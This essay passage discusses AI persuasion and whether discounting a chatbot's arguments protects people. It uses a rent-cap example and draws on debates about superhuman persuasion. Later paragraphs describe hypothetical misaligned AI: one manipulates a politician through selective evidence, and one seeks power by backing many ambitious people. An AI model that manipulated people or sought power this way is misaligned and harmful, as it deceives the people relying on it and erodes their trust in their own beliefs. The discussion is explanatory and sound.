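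Something similar could happen with rent caps. Suppose the tenant knows that evictions in a neighbouring city rose for two years after it capped rents and then fell for three. A chatbot tells her that landlords needed two years to adjust, so only the last three years show what the cap does. She can look up every number and still not know whether that explanation is true. She may miss a correct explanation if she ignores the chatbot because it gave her no new facts, but she may believe a false one, devised to fit the numbers, if she accepts it because it fits them.

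More data doesn't necessarily help her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a longer record gives persuaders more places to claim that things changed. Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably lead people to the truth either, because each has an incentive to offer the story that best fits the past. The winning story tends to make past events look unsurprising, so people learn too little from them.

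What people already know limits how far a reinterpretation can persuade them. A persuader can't use one successful free throw to convince anyone that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because people know that free throws are common and players like James are extremely rare.

Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the idea by showing that a persuader can supply interpretations before knowing what the listener will observe. The chatbot might tell the tenant that if evictions fall, the cap is working, and if they rise, landlords are retaliating and the city needs a stricter cap. Either result will then seem to support the cap. The tenant could protect herself by asking beforehand what result would count against it.

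### Would discounting protect people from a far more persuasive AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that AI can already out-persuade champion debaters in typed conversations. People disagree about how much further this could go.

Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), leans towards thinking that AI could surpass the best human persuaders, whom he compares to Usain Bolt. If a law of nature capped running speed at 15 miles an hour, we would expect many athletes to be bunched at that speed. Instead, a few outliers are far ahead of everyone else, which suggests that the record depends on how many people there are and not on a natural limit. He thinks the same is true of charisma. He suggests that such an AI might be only a few steps beyond a brilliant salesman or someone like Steve Jobs, and says he doesn't mean hypnosis.

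McKenna doubts this, because listeners may be what limits persuasion. People are hard to persuade because they are wary of what others tell them (epistemic vigilance), and marketing and propaganda usually have small effects. Part of McKenna's case is out of date, since it relied on research in which AI was only about as persuasive as ordinary people. But Alexander's comparison is about persuaders' abilities and doesn't show how far listeners can be persuaded.

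If AI becomes far more persuasive, discounting its arguments will be more justified than it is now. As a model gets better at defending false claims, the 90% in the tenant's example approaches the 95%, and the model's arguments lose their value as evidence. But the tenant may not be able to discount arguments that she finds convincing. Alexander had to stop listening to arguments about ancient history altogether, because they convinced him whenever he listened.

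The policy would also do more harm than just leaving people wrong about a few things. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns about systems that are extremely persuasive but not reliably truthful. If their arguments were everywhere, people would have reason to distrust any belief they had formed through argument, including the true ones. Such a reason, which philosophers call an undercutting defeater, removes the support for a belief without showing that it is false, as when you learn that your thermometer is broken. To protect themselves from bad arguments, people would then have to give up much of what they learn from good ones.

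It would also not be enough for most people to resist. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a debate with a friend who thought society would adapt to a persuasive AI and push back. The reply was that Lenin and Napoleon took power with only human abilities. An AI seeking power could back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress, so it would need to win over only a few. One commenter is less worried, at least about the near future, because AI may take much longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics, given that evolution has presumably been improving people's persuasiveness for a very long time.

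Discounting an AI's arguments would help least when people had good reason to trust the AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right, sometimes when the politician was wrong. The AI is *misaligned*, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend, and its aim is to make the politician distrust a longtime human adviser. It may not need to lie, because it can draw attention to some evidence and leave out the rest. A politician who stops to check everything will fall behind rivals who don't.

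A commenter replies that human experts already exaggerate the threats in their own field and let their politics influence their advice, and that democracies have survived this. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events become too complicated for politicians to follow, even with help from advisers who disagree with one another. On this view, persuasion is less of a danger than the temptation to defer to a very competent adviser on every question.

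McKenna worries more that a few powerful actors could control the supply of arguments and dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that people draw on when they discuss politics. This could happen even if every argument were sound and no AI were more persuasive than a person. A tenant who carefully discounted each argument for a rent cap still couldn't account for proposals she had never heard of.
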